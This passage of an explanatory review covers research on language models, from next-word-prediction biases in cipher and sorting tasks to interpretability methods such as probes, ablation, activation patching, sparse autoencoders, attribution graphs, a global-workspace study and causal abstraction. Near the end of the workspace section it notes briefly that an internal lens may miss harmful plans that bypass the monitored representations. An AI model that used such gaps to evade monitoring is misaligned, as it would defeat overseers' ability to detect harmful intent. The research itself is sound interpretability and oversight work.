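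Task frequency also had a strong effect. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. The method is the same for all three, but shifts of 1 and 3 are among the most common in web text, and the shift of 3 is common because Julius Caesar used it. For sorting, the researchers checked whether reverse order might simply be harder. References to alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in web text as references to reverse alphabetical order, but references to ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82 per cent accuracy in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order, so reversing the order did not in itself make sorting much harder.

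Some results fitted the predictions less well. A shift of 13 is by far the most common online, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. Claude 3 also decoded several rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method. As predicted, improbable inputs had little effect on most tasks. The exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, where GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99 per cent for the people mentioned most often online to 23 per cent for those mentioned least. A model cannot work out a birthday from a name, so it must learn each one separately.

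A conventional benchmark would probably have missed the effect of answer probability. To test cipher decoding, most people would encode natural sentences, nearly all of which are probable. They would have little reason to add nonsense unless they were thinking about next-word prediction.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that the models cannot do them. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy on ciphers, but the model still did better on common shifts and probable sentences.

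### When developers add a second objective

McCoy and colleagues left the later stages of training out of their original analysis because next-word prediction makes up much more of training than those stages do. But if the training objective explains a system's behaviour, adding another objective should change that behaviour.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a reward, to train o1 to solve problems by writing out its reasoning before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1 on some of the same tasks. It did considerably better than earlier models on many of them, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 92 per cent for the most probable sentences to 47 per cent for the least probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens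 when the answer was improbable.

At first, o1 seemed to do equally well on common and rare tasks, but its scores were so high that they left little room for a difference. The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. With less probable sentences, it was also better at the common cipher than at a rare one. On acronyms, which were not made harder, o1 scored 100 per cent with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters, but used far more tokens on the second letters. On three other pairs of tasks, the token counts were almost identical.

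McCoy and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning improved o1's reasoning, while next-word prediction left it sensitive to probability. This explanation is plausible but rather flexible. OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, and one can attribute any improvement to the reasoning stage and any remaining weakness to next-word prediction. A stricter test would be to give copies of one network different amounts of each kind of training and predict in advance how sensitive each copy would be to probability.

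The study tested a version of o1 from September 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how accurate the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 are. Testing whether those models still favour probable answers would require harder problems, and probably measuring token counts as well, because o1 was already close to perfect on several tasks. Researchers would also have to stop the models from running code. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better when it could write a program for the task, as they would expect, since a decoding program works equally well on any sentence.

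### Comparing a system with an ideal

Knowing the task also lets a researcher work out what a perfect answer would be and study how a system departs from it. Probability theory is convenient for this because its rules apply even when nobody knows the true probabilities. For any events A and B, these two sums should equal zero:

- P(A) + P(not A) − 1
- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

The probabilities of rain and no rain should add up to 1. If a model gives a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 40 per cent chance of no rain, then 0.7 + 0.4 − 1 is 0.1 instead of zero, so the two estimates cannot both be right, whether or not it rains. Ku and colleagues describe a study in which Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of logically related events and combined its answers into sums that should also equal zero. The results differed from zero systematically,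 in a pattern similar to people's.

The pattern of results across several sums can help to identify the process behind the judgements, because two processes may give the same result on one sum but different results on another. Suppose that a system pulls every estimate towards 50 per cent by reporting 0.1 + 0.8p when the true probability is p. The two sums above will still be zero, because the errors cancel. But P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A), which should also be zero, will come to 0.1. A system that added 0.1 to every probability would also get 0.1 on this sum, but it would get 0.2 on the first one.

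When GPT-4 was asked the same question repeatedly, its estimates varied most for events that it rated, on average, as moderately likely, and least for those near 0 or 100 per cent. People's estimates do the same. The system would produce this pattern if it called up n examples and reported the share in which the event happened. The variance would then be p(1 − p)/n, where p is the chance that the event happens in any one example, and this is largest when p is one half. But estimates that average close to 0 or 100 have little room to vary because the scale stops there, so many other noisy processes would produce a similar curve. The pattern is therefore fairly weak evidence for this explanation.

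Researchers can also use Bayes' rule in reverse, to infer a model's prior assumptions from its predictions. Suppose someone has to guess a man's age at death from his current age. Since most people expect a lifespan of around 80 years, the guess should be about the same whether he is 20 or 40. For something with no typical duration, a sensible guess of the total grows with the time already elapsed, and under one common prior it is exactly double that time. How the guesses change therefore reveals the prior. Ku and colleagues report that Griffiths and others used this method to recover GPT-4's assumptions about how large various things are or how long they last.

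Zhu and Griffiths used a different method, called iterated learning, to study language models' prior assumptions about subjects including cause and effect and the arrival of superhuman AI. The researcher gives the model some evidence, generates new evidence from its answer, and asks again. Over many rounds, the original evidence stops affecting the answers, and they settle into a pattern that matches the model's prior assumptions.

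Both methods assume that the model combines evidence with its prior roughly as Bayes' rule requires. GPT-4's incoherent probabilities are a reason to be cautious about this assumption. Ku and colleagues reply that Bayes' rule is a useful ideal even for a system that only roughly follows it, because the system's departures from it show what still needs explaining.

### What the objective leaves open

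One objection is that different objectives can produce the same behaviour. McCoy and colleagues accept that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likelier sentences, and that almost any system that learns from statistics would do better on common tasks. Their results are therefore good evidence that training on text explains these quirks, but weaker evidence that predicting the *next* word does.

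The objective also does not determine the algorithm, just as the rules of addition do not determine whether a cash register uses decimal or binary digits. In one experiment from the 2023 version by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 was better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. It may have learned a general procedure that the mention helped it to use, or it may have memorised many pairs of temperatures. McCoy and colleagues used only numbers above 500 that were not multiples of 10, which people rarely convert online, but they still could not rule out memorisation. An uninformative opening sentence also improved accuracy, though that improvement is less obviously related to temperature.

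Keller and Eisenmann similarly criticise people who infer that a language model's processing must be simple because its training objective is. Evolution selects roughly for survival and reproduction, they argue, but it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Predicting text may likewise require a model to develop complicated intermediate goals and abilities. If so, it may be easier to use the objective to explain an ability after it has been observed than to predict it beforehand.

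McCoy and colleagues argue that a model's training objective narrows the search for its algorithm. They use the objective to suggest how the model might approach a task, work out what behaviour that approach would produce, and then test for that behaviour. They don't expect the objective to explain everything, and they acknowledge that similar explanations in biology can be incomplete or misleading.

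The same reasoning can guide a search inside a network. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2025) starts from what a language model would need to remember about earlier text in order to predict the rest. To predict a coin of unknown bias, for example, it is enough to know how many heads and tails have come up, regardless of their order. Statisticians call such a summary a predictive sufficient statistic. The researchers argued that a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents text, should contain such summaries. They checked this with probes, small separate networks trained to read chosen information from a larger one. In ordinary language, for example, they looked for the mixture of topics in a document and found that large language models encoded it. They worked out what to look for from the training objective, but finding the information in a network does not establish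 that the network uses it.

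## Studying a network's internal parts as neuroscientists study brains

To learn whether a network uses a piece of information, a researcher can change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes. Neuroscientists can rarely do this, because they record a tiny fraction of a brain's neurons at a time and the brain has changed slightly by the next trial. In an artificial network, a researcher can read every activation exactly, alter one, and run the same input again with everything else unchanged.

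Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks research should start from a network's internal parts. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) describes this bottom-up approach, mechanistic interpretability, as an attempt to study models "without a priori theories". The main argument for this approach is that outside theories may mislead researchers. Several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and a researcher looking for one of them may find apparent signs of it and stop looking.

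In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network they had trained does clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round, so that nine hours after 8 o'clock is 5 o'clock. The network had learned to treat each number as an angle and to combine the angles using trigonometric rules such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Few people would have guessed this mechanism, and a researcher looking for carried digits would have missed it.

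Vilas and colleagues reply that working without a theory still involves assumptions, because researchers must choose which parts to examine, which inputs to use and which behaviours to measure, and then interpret the results. They add that projects to map the brain's connections in fine detail were based on similar hopes and explained less about thinking than their supporters expected.

Most of the methods have a rough counterpart in neuroscience. Ku and colleagues list single-cell recording, brain scanning and optogenetics alongside the newer tools for networks, but don't match them one to one.

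### Finding what a unit responds to

In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some neurons in a cat's visual cortex fired most for a bar of light at a particular angle. Researchers can study a unit in an image network in a similar way, by running thousands of photographs through the network and collecting the ones that activate the unit most.

*Feature visualisation* creates an image for the unit instead. A program starts with random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase that activation, and repeats. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The resulting images tend to look like television static, so researchers add constraints that favour more natural ones. Neuroscientists have since borrowed the idea. In 2019, Carlos Ponce and colleagues used an image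 generator to evolve pictures that made individual neurons in monkeys fire strongly.

Synthetic images are less useful than ordinary photographs for predicting what will activate a unit. Judy Borowski and colleagues showed people images that strongly activated a unit and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People were right 82 per cent of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92 per cent after seeing photographs.

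A unit can also respond to unrelated things. Olah and his colleagues found one that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Tolga Bolukbasi and others found that a unit in a language model could seem to stand for one idea when they looked at the sentences that activated it most in one collection of text, and for a different idea when they used another collection. Feature visualisation and its photographic equivalent therefore suggest what activates a unit, at least among the inputs tried, but they can't establish what the rest of the network does with that activation.

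### Decoding a stored sum

Neuroscientists can often tell from a brain scan whether a person is looking at a face or a house. They train a classifier on scans labelled with what the person saw, then test it on new scans. A probe is a classifier trained and tested in the same way on a network's activations.

Dieuwke Hupkes, Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema used probes in 2018 to find out how small networks did nested arithmetic. Zednik later chose their method as one of his test cases for explainable AI. The networks read a sum such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) one symbol at a time and gave the answer at the end, so they had to keep some record of the earlier symbols.

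Hupkes and colleagues compared two strategies. A *recursive* strategy works out the innermost bracket first and sets the 5 aside until it is needed. A *cumulative* strategy keeps a running total and reverses the signs inside any bracket that follows a minus sign, so it treats the sum as 5 − 2 + 3 − 7. Both give −1, but they store different numbers along the way.

| Symbol just read | Recursive: current result | Cumulative: running total |
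|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2, with 5 set aside | 3 |
| 3 | −1, with 5 set aside | 6 |
| 7 | 6, with 5 set aside | −1 |
| Last bracket | −1 | −1 |

After the 3, a network using the recursive strategy should be storing −1, and one using the cumulative strategy should be storing 6. A simple probe estimates the stored number as w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b, where each a is the activation of one unit. Training chooses the values of w and b that give the best estimates over many sums. The researchers trained probes on the numbers that each strategy should store, then tested them on new sums. The probes estimated the cumulative strategy's numbers much more accurately. The researchers could also read from the activations whether the network should add or subtract the next number, which a cumulative strategy needs to keep track of.

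Comparing two strategies gives better evidence than a single successful probe would. Still, the network may use a third strategy whose stored numbers happen to resemble running totals. It might also store the recursive results in a form that such a simple probe cannot read.

A more powerful probe has the opposite problem, because it may do the arithmetic itself. Even if the activations only recorded the symbols so far, a large enough probe could learn to calculate 6 from them. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by training the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about what the network has computed.

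Even a well-designed probe finds only the information its maker chose to look for. To check whether a network also uses that information, Mario Giulianelli, Hupkes and others studied the language network that Gulordava's team had tested on grammar. With a probe that detected whether the subject was singular or plural, they corrected the network's activations partway through a sentence. The network then chose the right verb form more often, which is evidence that it used the information the probe had found.

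### Switching parts off

Much of neurologists' early knowledge of the brain came from injuries. In 1861, Paul Broca described a patient who could say little except "tan" and who had damage in the left frontal lobe. Such injuries spread across neighbouring areas, and the brain may reorganise itself afterwards. Ablation, which disables chosen parts of an artificial neural network, is more precise. A researcher usually sets the chosen activations to zero and can restore them a moment later.

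In 2018, David Bau and colleagues studied the units inside image generators, which turn lists of random numbers into pictures. They looked for units whose activity matched the location of a particular kind of object, and found some that were active where a generator of church scenes drew trees. When they switched these units off, the trees disappeared and the rest of the scene stayed much the same. In some places the generator drew parts of the building that the trees had hidden. Switching on "door" units added doors to walls but had little effect in the sky, so a unit's effect depended on the surrounding scene.

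Some objects were harder to remove than others. In pictures of conference rooms, ablation removed curtains and windows, but tables and chairs mostly became smaller or fewer. Either the generator used many more units to draw furniture, or the researchers had not found the right ones.

In language models, the best-known ablation study concerns attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose that an unfamiliar surname, which the software cuts into "Zel" and "kova", appears twice in a text. After the second "Zel", a good prediction is "kova", even if the model never saw the name in training. Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied the heads that do this, called *induction heads*. They work together with another head in an earlier layer:

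1. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of the first "kova" carries a note that "Zel" preceded it.
2. At the second "Zel", the induction head searches for a position with a matching note and finds the first "kova".
3. It copies that token forward, which makes "kova" a more likely prediction.

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads also explain a broader ability called in-context learning, in which models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more preceding text to use. They measured it by subtracting the average error at the 50th token from the average error at the 500th. In small models made up only of attention layers, switching off induction heads removed most of this improvement, while switching off other heads usually had a much smaller effect. They also changed the design so that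 even a one-layer network could form induction heads, and its in-context learning improved. For large models, they had much weaker evidence, mostly that the heads and the ability appeared at the same point in training.

An ablation that causes damage shows that the network needed the part under those conditions but, as Vilas and colleagues point out, not what operation the part performs. The induction-head study is convincing largely because the researchers could also describe each step. Setting an activation to zero can put the network into a state it never normally enters, so the damage may have little to do with the missing information. Some researchers substitute the unit's average activation to reduce this problem.

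Removing a part that does important work may also change a network's behavior very little. When Thomas McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention layer of a language model, later layers partly made up for the loss, although the model had never been trained with parts missing.

### Replacing one state with another

Optogenetics lets neuroscientists switch chosen neurons on or off within milliseconds by making them produce a light-sensitive protein and then shining light on them. Activation patching gives researchers similar but finer control over a network, because they can insert the exact activations that the network had while processing a different input.

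In 2022, Kevin Meng, Bau and others used a method with three basic steps to find where a language model retrieves facts. First, they run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of", and it predicts "Seattle". Next, they run it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which obscures which building the sentence is about. In a third run, they keep the noise but restore the activations at a single layer and token from the first run.

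In a hypothetical example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.9 in the first run, 0.1 in the second and 0.7 in the third. The patch has then recovered (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1), or 75 per cent, of the probability lost to the noise. In the actual experiments, patching the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a particularly large effect.

Patching can identify activations that carry a difference between two inputs, but it doesn't show that the model stores the fact in those layers. Peter Hase and colleagues found that the patching results hardly predicted which layers' weights were best to change when editing a fact. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the original researchers may have misdescribed what the layers do because they had not worked out every step between the question and the answer.

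### From units to features

Some units respond to both cats and cars, which suggests that single units may be the wrong parts to study. Many researchers now think that networks represent a concept as a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across many units. This lets a network represent more concepts than it has units.

Two units could represent three concepts with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. The first unit responds to all three concepts, so its activation alone is hard to interpret. But if only one concept is present at a time, the two activations together identify it. This arrangement, called superposition, works best when most concepts are absent most of the time.

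A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover the concepts. It is a second network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of patterns, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed pattern called a feature and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

(squared error in rebuilding x) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The f values cannot be negative, so the second term penalises using many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features but usually a less accurate copy of x.

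In 2023, an Anthropic team used this method to break a layer of 512 units in a small language model into several thousand features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. A year later, the company found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a much larger model. When researchers held the feature's activation at many times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes about, although activation this high would never normally occur.

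Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts in advance, which suits Olah's approach. People or other AI models must still name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, which carries the same risks as naming single units. The features also depend on the researcher's choices. For example, a larger autoencoder may split one feature into several. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda reported that ordinary probes detected harmful requests in unfamiliar settings better than probes built on these features did. A set of features can be easy to interpret and still leave out important information.

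### Tracing one answer

Knowing which features a model has does not explain how one leads to another. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, traced these connections with *attribution graphs*. The researchers first trained a replacement for part of the model, built from features that imitate the original layers' computations. They then ran one prompt and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones, roughly its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection. They removed the small contributions to produce a diagram of the main steps.

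Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital and made "Austin" a more likely answer. The graph also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin, which might only reflect how often the two names appear together.

The researchers tested the graph on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". When they substituted features for other places, it gave those places' capitals, including Constantinople for the Byzantine Empire. A simple association between Dallas and Austin would not explain these answers, so the model must have used the intermediate step of identifying Texas.

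A graph like this explains only one answer to one prompt. It doesn't explain why the attention heads attended to particular tokens, because the researchers held the attention patterns fixed. Lindsey and colleagues report getting satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

### A theory of consciousness applied to a language model

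In July 2026, another Anthropic team took its hypotheses from an outside source, global workspace theory, although Olah had warned against doing this. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example that people are unaware of the circuits that adjust their posture, but have access to a deliberate plan about where to go shopping. To explain this difference, the theory proposes that the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, mostly without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that all the processors can read.

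Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took five properties from this account. People can report the contents of the workspace, bring them to mind deliberately, reason with them and use them for many purposes, while routine processing goes on without them. The team then looked for representations with the same properties in language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

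They began with reportability. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the words the model produces now or later. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers. For layer ℓ, the team computed

J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ small change in layer ℓ)

over 1,000 pieces of text. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one context. Multiplying the activations by J, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a ranked list of the words that those activations generally dispose the model to say. Each word in the vocabulary also gets its own direction in the activations. The team calls combinations of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, the *J-space*. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

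When the team asked the model to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model said it. Swapping the soccer direction for the rugby one made the model say "Rugby". This is expected because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. A harder test is whether the same directions matter for thoughts the model never puts into words.

The team asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across many such questions, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the spider direction did not simply contain some of the answer.

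The researchers also built representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped the two parts separately on 90 questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
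| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The part inside the J-space made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of each representation, so its effect was large for its size. The last row suggests that the rest worked mostly by changing the J-space later.

The evidence that the model can use one concept in many ways was more mixed. The team replaced "France" with "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents, and made similar swaps for months, animals and numbers. The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may not have found the right directions for them.

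Routine processing seemed to bypass the J-space. When the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space as the model read a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at roughly the right length, though no count appeared in the lens. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke the lines.

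The team also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, across a range of layers. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. But with the heaviest ablation, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

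These results fit the theory's division between flexible and automatic processing, but Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for language models, as not needing the J-space. Automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition, so testing the theory requires another way to classify tasks as flexible or automatic before running the experiments.

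### What the workspace claim amounts to

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have subjective experiences, and they do not claim to have found everything that the theory attributes to the brain. They have not identified separate specialised processors. Information also moves only forwards within a single pass through the network, whereas the brain's workspace is thought to depend on signals that loop back.

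*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains differing assessments by outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment. They include Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory. Dehaene and Naccache see many parallels, but say that "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace, still needs a full demonstration. After they raised this, Anthropic's team fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the model, the activations switched sharply to one country or the other.

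Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test in which people must avoid an obvious response. Gurnee's team gave the model a description that implied France and asked it to name a different country. Ablating the France direction in the earlier workspace layers made the model wrongly answer "France" about five times as often, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked. Researchers working only from the network's parts would have had little reason to run this test, so the borrowed theory was useful here whether or not the comparison with consciousness holds.

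In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that some representations are more available for reasoning and report than others. They are less sure that the more available ones form a single workspace, because different representations might become available through separate mechanisms. The lens selects directions that strongly affect later words, so the broad influence of these directions inside the model may partly result from how the team chose them.

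Nanda provides the most useful check on the findings themselves, since he works for a competitor and reproduced the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but has no strong opinion on comparing it to a global workspace. He also argues that one could expect such a memory without any theory of consciousness. A model that answers a two-step question must keep the first result somewhere, and a shared format lets many later components use it.

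The lens gives an incomplete view of this memory. It shows only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it lists "spider" and "legs" without showing how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues cannot make sense of some of its lists. They also warn against relying on the lens alone to catch harmful plans, because a behaviour that training has made routine might bypass the J-space. They have not yet found the mechanism that puts information into the J-space.

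## Building models constrained by both behaviour and internal structure

A bank that uses a credit-scoring network needs to predict how the network will treat future customers, for instance whether it will treat women and men equally. A carmaker whose vision network sometimes misses cyclists also needs to know what to change inside the network to fix the fault. Budding and Zednik use these examples to argue that trusting an AI system requires being able to both predict and control it, a standard they take from the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI.

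The philosophers Kästner and Crook point out in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that laypeople's trust in a technology often rests on the belief that somebody understands it deeply. This can explain why people trust airliners without being able to predict or repair them. Budding and Zednik's standard therefore makes most sense as a requirement for experts. Budding and Zednik argue that most existing methods of explanation meet only half of it.

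### Prediction without control, and control without prediction

A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to reproduce an opaque system's outputs from the same inputs. LIME, which highlighted part of the picture of the pug, builds a separate surrogate for each input it explains. It fits a linear formula to the network's outputs for slightly changed versions of that input, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original.

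Suppose a network takes two numbers and returns their product. For the inputs 2 and 3, LIME should find a formula close to

g(x₁, x₂) = 6 + 3(x₁ − 2) + 2(x₂ − 3)

For inputs of 2.1 and 3.1, the surrogate formula gives 6.5 and the network gives 6.51. For 5 and 6, the formula gives 21 and the network gives 30, so the formula is reliable only near the original input.

In tree extraction, researchers try to copy the network's behaviour on all inputs. They train a decision tree, which is a branching series of simple questions, on the network's outputs. For a network that assesses loan applications, the first question might be whether the applicant earns more than a certain amount, and the next whether they have missed a payment. Larger trees can copy the network more closely but are harder to read.

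A surrogate can copy a network's behaviour without working in the same way. The network in the example might multiply its inputs directly, or it might compute ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) ÷ 4, which always gives the same answer. LIME would produce the same formula in both cases. If the second network developed a fault in how it adds x₁ and x₂, an engineer couldn't tell from the surrogate that the network performs this addition.

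Budding and Zednik conclude that such methods rarely support interventions on a system's internal parts. They are right, but people can control a system in other ways. Geirhos and colleagues reduced a network's reliance on texture by retraining it on different pictures, without knowing which units were responsible. A rejected borrower might also use a surrogate model to decide which debt to pay off. Knowing the internal parts matters most when retraining is expensive or might damage other abilities.

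Studies of single units have the opposite weakness. If researchers find a unit that responds to pointy ears, they can suppress it and see which pictures the network then classifies differently. They still don't know how the unit interacts with thousands of others, so they can't predict how the network will handle a new collection of animals.

Budding and Zednik therefore want cognitive models that reproduce a system's behaviour when run and whose parts correspond to parts of the system that researchers can change. The drift-diffusion model, for example, predicts people's choices and response times. To check whether its parts correspond to parts of the brain, neuroscientists have looked for neurons whose activity builds up during a decision, as the model's running total of evidence does.

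### Finding a candidate model

Budding and Zednik describe two ways cognitive scientists come up with such models. In one, which the philosopher Robert Cummins called *functional analysis*, researchers divide a complex ability into simpler and simpler ones until each can be matched to a physical part. For example, they might divide learning a language into learning its grammar and learning what its words mean.

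Budding and Zednik think the research on induction heads followed this strategy, because the researchers treated in-context learning as one component of predicting the next word and then looked for the parts of the network responsible for it. They therefore count the research as cognitive modelling, whereas Vilas and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as bottom-up. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the researchers chose a behaviour to explain but also spent much of their effort taking small networks apart.

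The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer named the other strategy *tools-to-theories*. He observed that once psychologists relied on statistical tests in their own work, they began to describe the mind as an intuitive statistician. Budding and Zednik apply the idea to engineering. If engineers have a good algorithm for a task, researchers can propose that the brain or network uses it too, and look for traces of it there. This makes the search much shorter, but researchers can only propose algorithms that somebody already knows.

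### Testing a model with causal abstraction

Either strategy produces a guess, which researchers then have to test against the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed a way to do this and illustrated it with a network that adds three numbers. A person might add the first two and then add the third. As a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one, this becomes

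S₁ = X + Y
W = Z
S₂ = S₁ + W

where S₂ is the answer. The hypothesis is that the network works in the same way, with one group of units, L₁, playing the role of S₁ and another group, L₂, playing the role of W.

Researchers test this with an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching applied to the causal model and the network in parallel. It uses two inputs, here a base (1, 2, 3) and a source (4, 5, 6).

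1. In the causal model, S₁ is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. The researchers run the base but set S₁ to 9. W is still 3, so the answer changes from 6 to 12.
2. In the network, they run the source and record the activations at L₁. They then run the base again with those activations inserted at L₁.
3. They compare the two answers. If L₁ plays the role of S₁, the network should also answer 12.

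One such match doesn't establish that L₁ stores X + Y. Every number in this source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them adds 6 to the total. The network would therefore also answer 12 if L₁ stored X + Z or Y + Z. A less regular source, such as (4, 6, 9), would produce a different answer for each of the three possibilities.

| What L₁ supplies to the answer | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 6, 9) |
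|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| X | 9 | 9 |
| X + Y | 12 | 13 |
| X + Z | 12 | 15 |
| Y + Z | 12 | 16 |
| X + Y + Z | 15 | 19 |

The formal definition requires a match for every pair of inputs. Let C(b; S₁ ← s) be the causal model's answer to base b when S₁ has the value it would have for source s, and let N(b; L₁ ← s) be the network's answer after the corresponding replacement. Then

C(b; S₁ ← s) = N(b; L₁ ← s) for every b and s

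and the same must hold for W and L₂. More generally, researchers assign each variable in the causal model its own group of units, with no overlap between groups. The causal model is an *abstraction* of the network if every intervention on its variables has the same effect as the matching intervention on the units. Some units may belong to no group, so a causal model with a few variables can describe a network with thousands of connections.

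Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of pairs for which the two answers agree. Even a perfect score would not show that L₁ holds the sum of X and Y. It might hold the two numbers separately, because replacing both has the same effect on the answer as replacing their sum. Researchers can investigate this by testing rival models at the same place in the network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares five such models for GPT-2 small, an early language model trained for the study to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In one model the numbers are still separate, in each of three others a different pair has been added, and in the last all three have been added. The paper proposes combining simple models when each is only partly faithful to the network.

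Geiger and colleagues also tried their method on a language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were full of words like "every", "no" and "not". The correct answers came from a causal model that compares matching phrases and works up to the whole sentence. A network based on the language model BERT scored 88 per cent, and interchange interventions showed that it partly followed the same steps as the causal model. A simpler network scored 46 per cent and had no such structure. The structure plausibly explains BERT's success, but the two networks also differed in design and earlier training.

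### When a variable is spread across many units

Budding and Zednik worry that some functions have no single location. If many layers contribute to a behaviour, the explanation may be hard to understand, and changing one part may cause serious damage elsewhere. Matching each variable to its own group of units is especially hard in such a network.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, loosened this requirement. Suppose two units store one variable as the sum of their activations and another as the difference. The activations are (3, 1) for the base and (6, 2) for the source, so the sums are 4 and 8 and the differences are 2 and 4. To replace only the first variable, researchers need a sum of 8 and a difference of 2, so they set the units to 5 and 3 rather than to their source values of 6 and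 2.

Geometrically, the researchers have rotated the axes along which they measure the activations. *Distributed alignment search* finds a suitable rotation automatically. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until the interventions produce the answers the causal model predicts.

Psychologists study abstract thought with a task in which participants see two pairs of objects and judge whether the pairs show the same relation. Two matching pairs count as the same, and so do two mismatched pairs. People and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it. An obvious algorithm is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that researchers trained a neural network to do the task but could match this algorithm to groups of the network's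 units only after a rotation.

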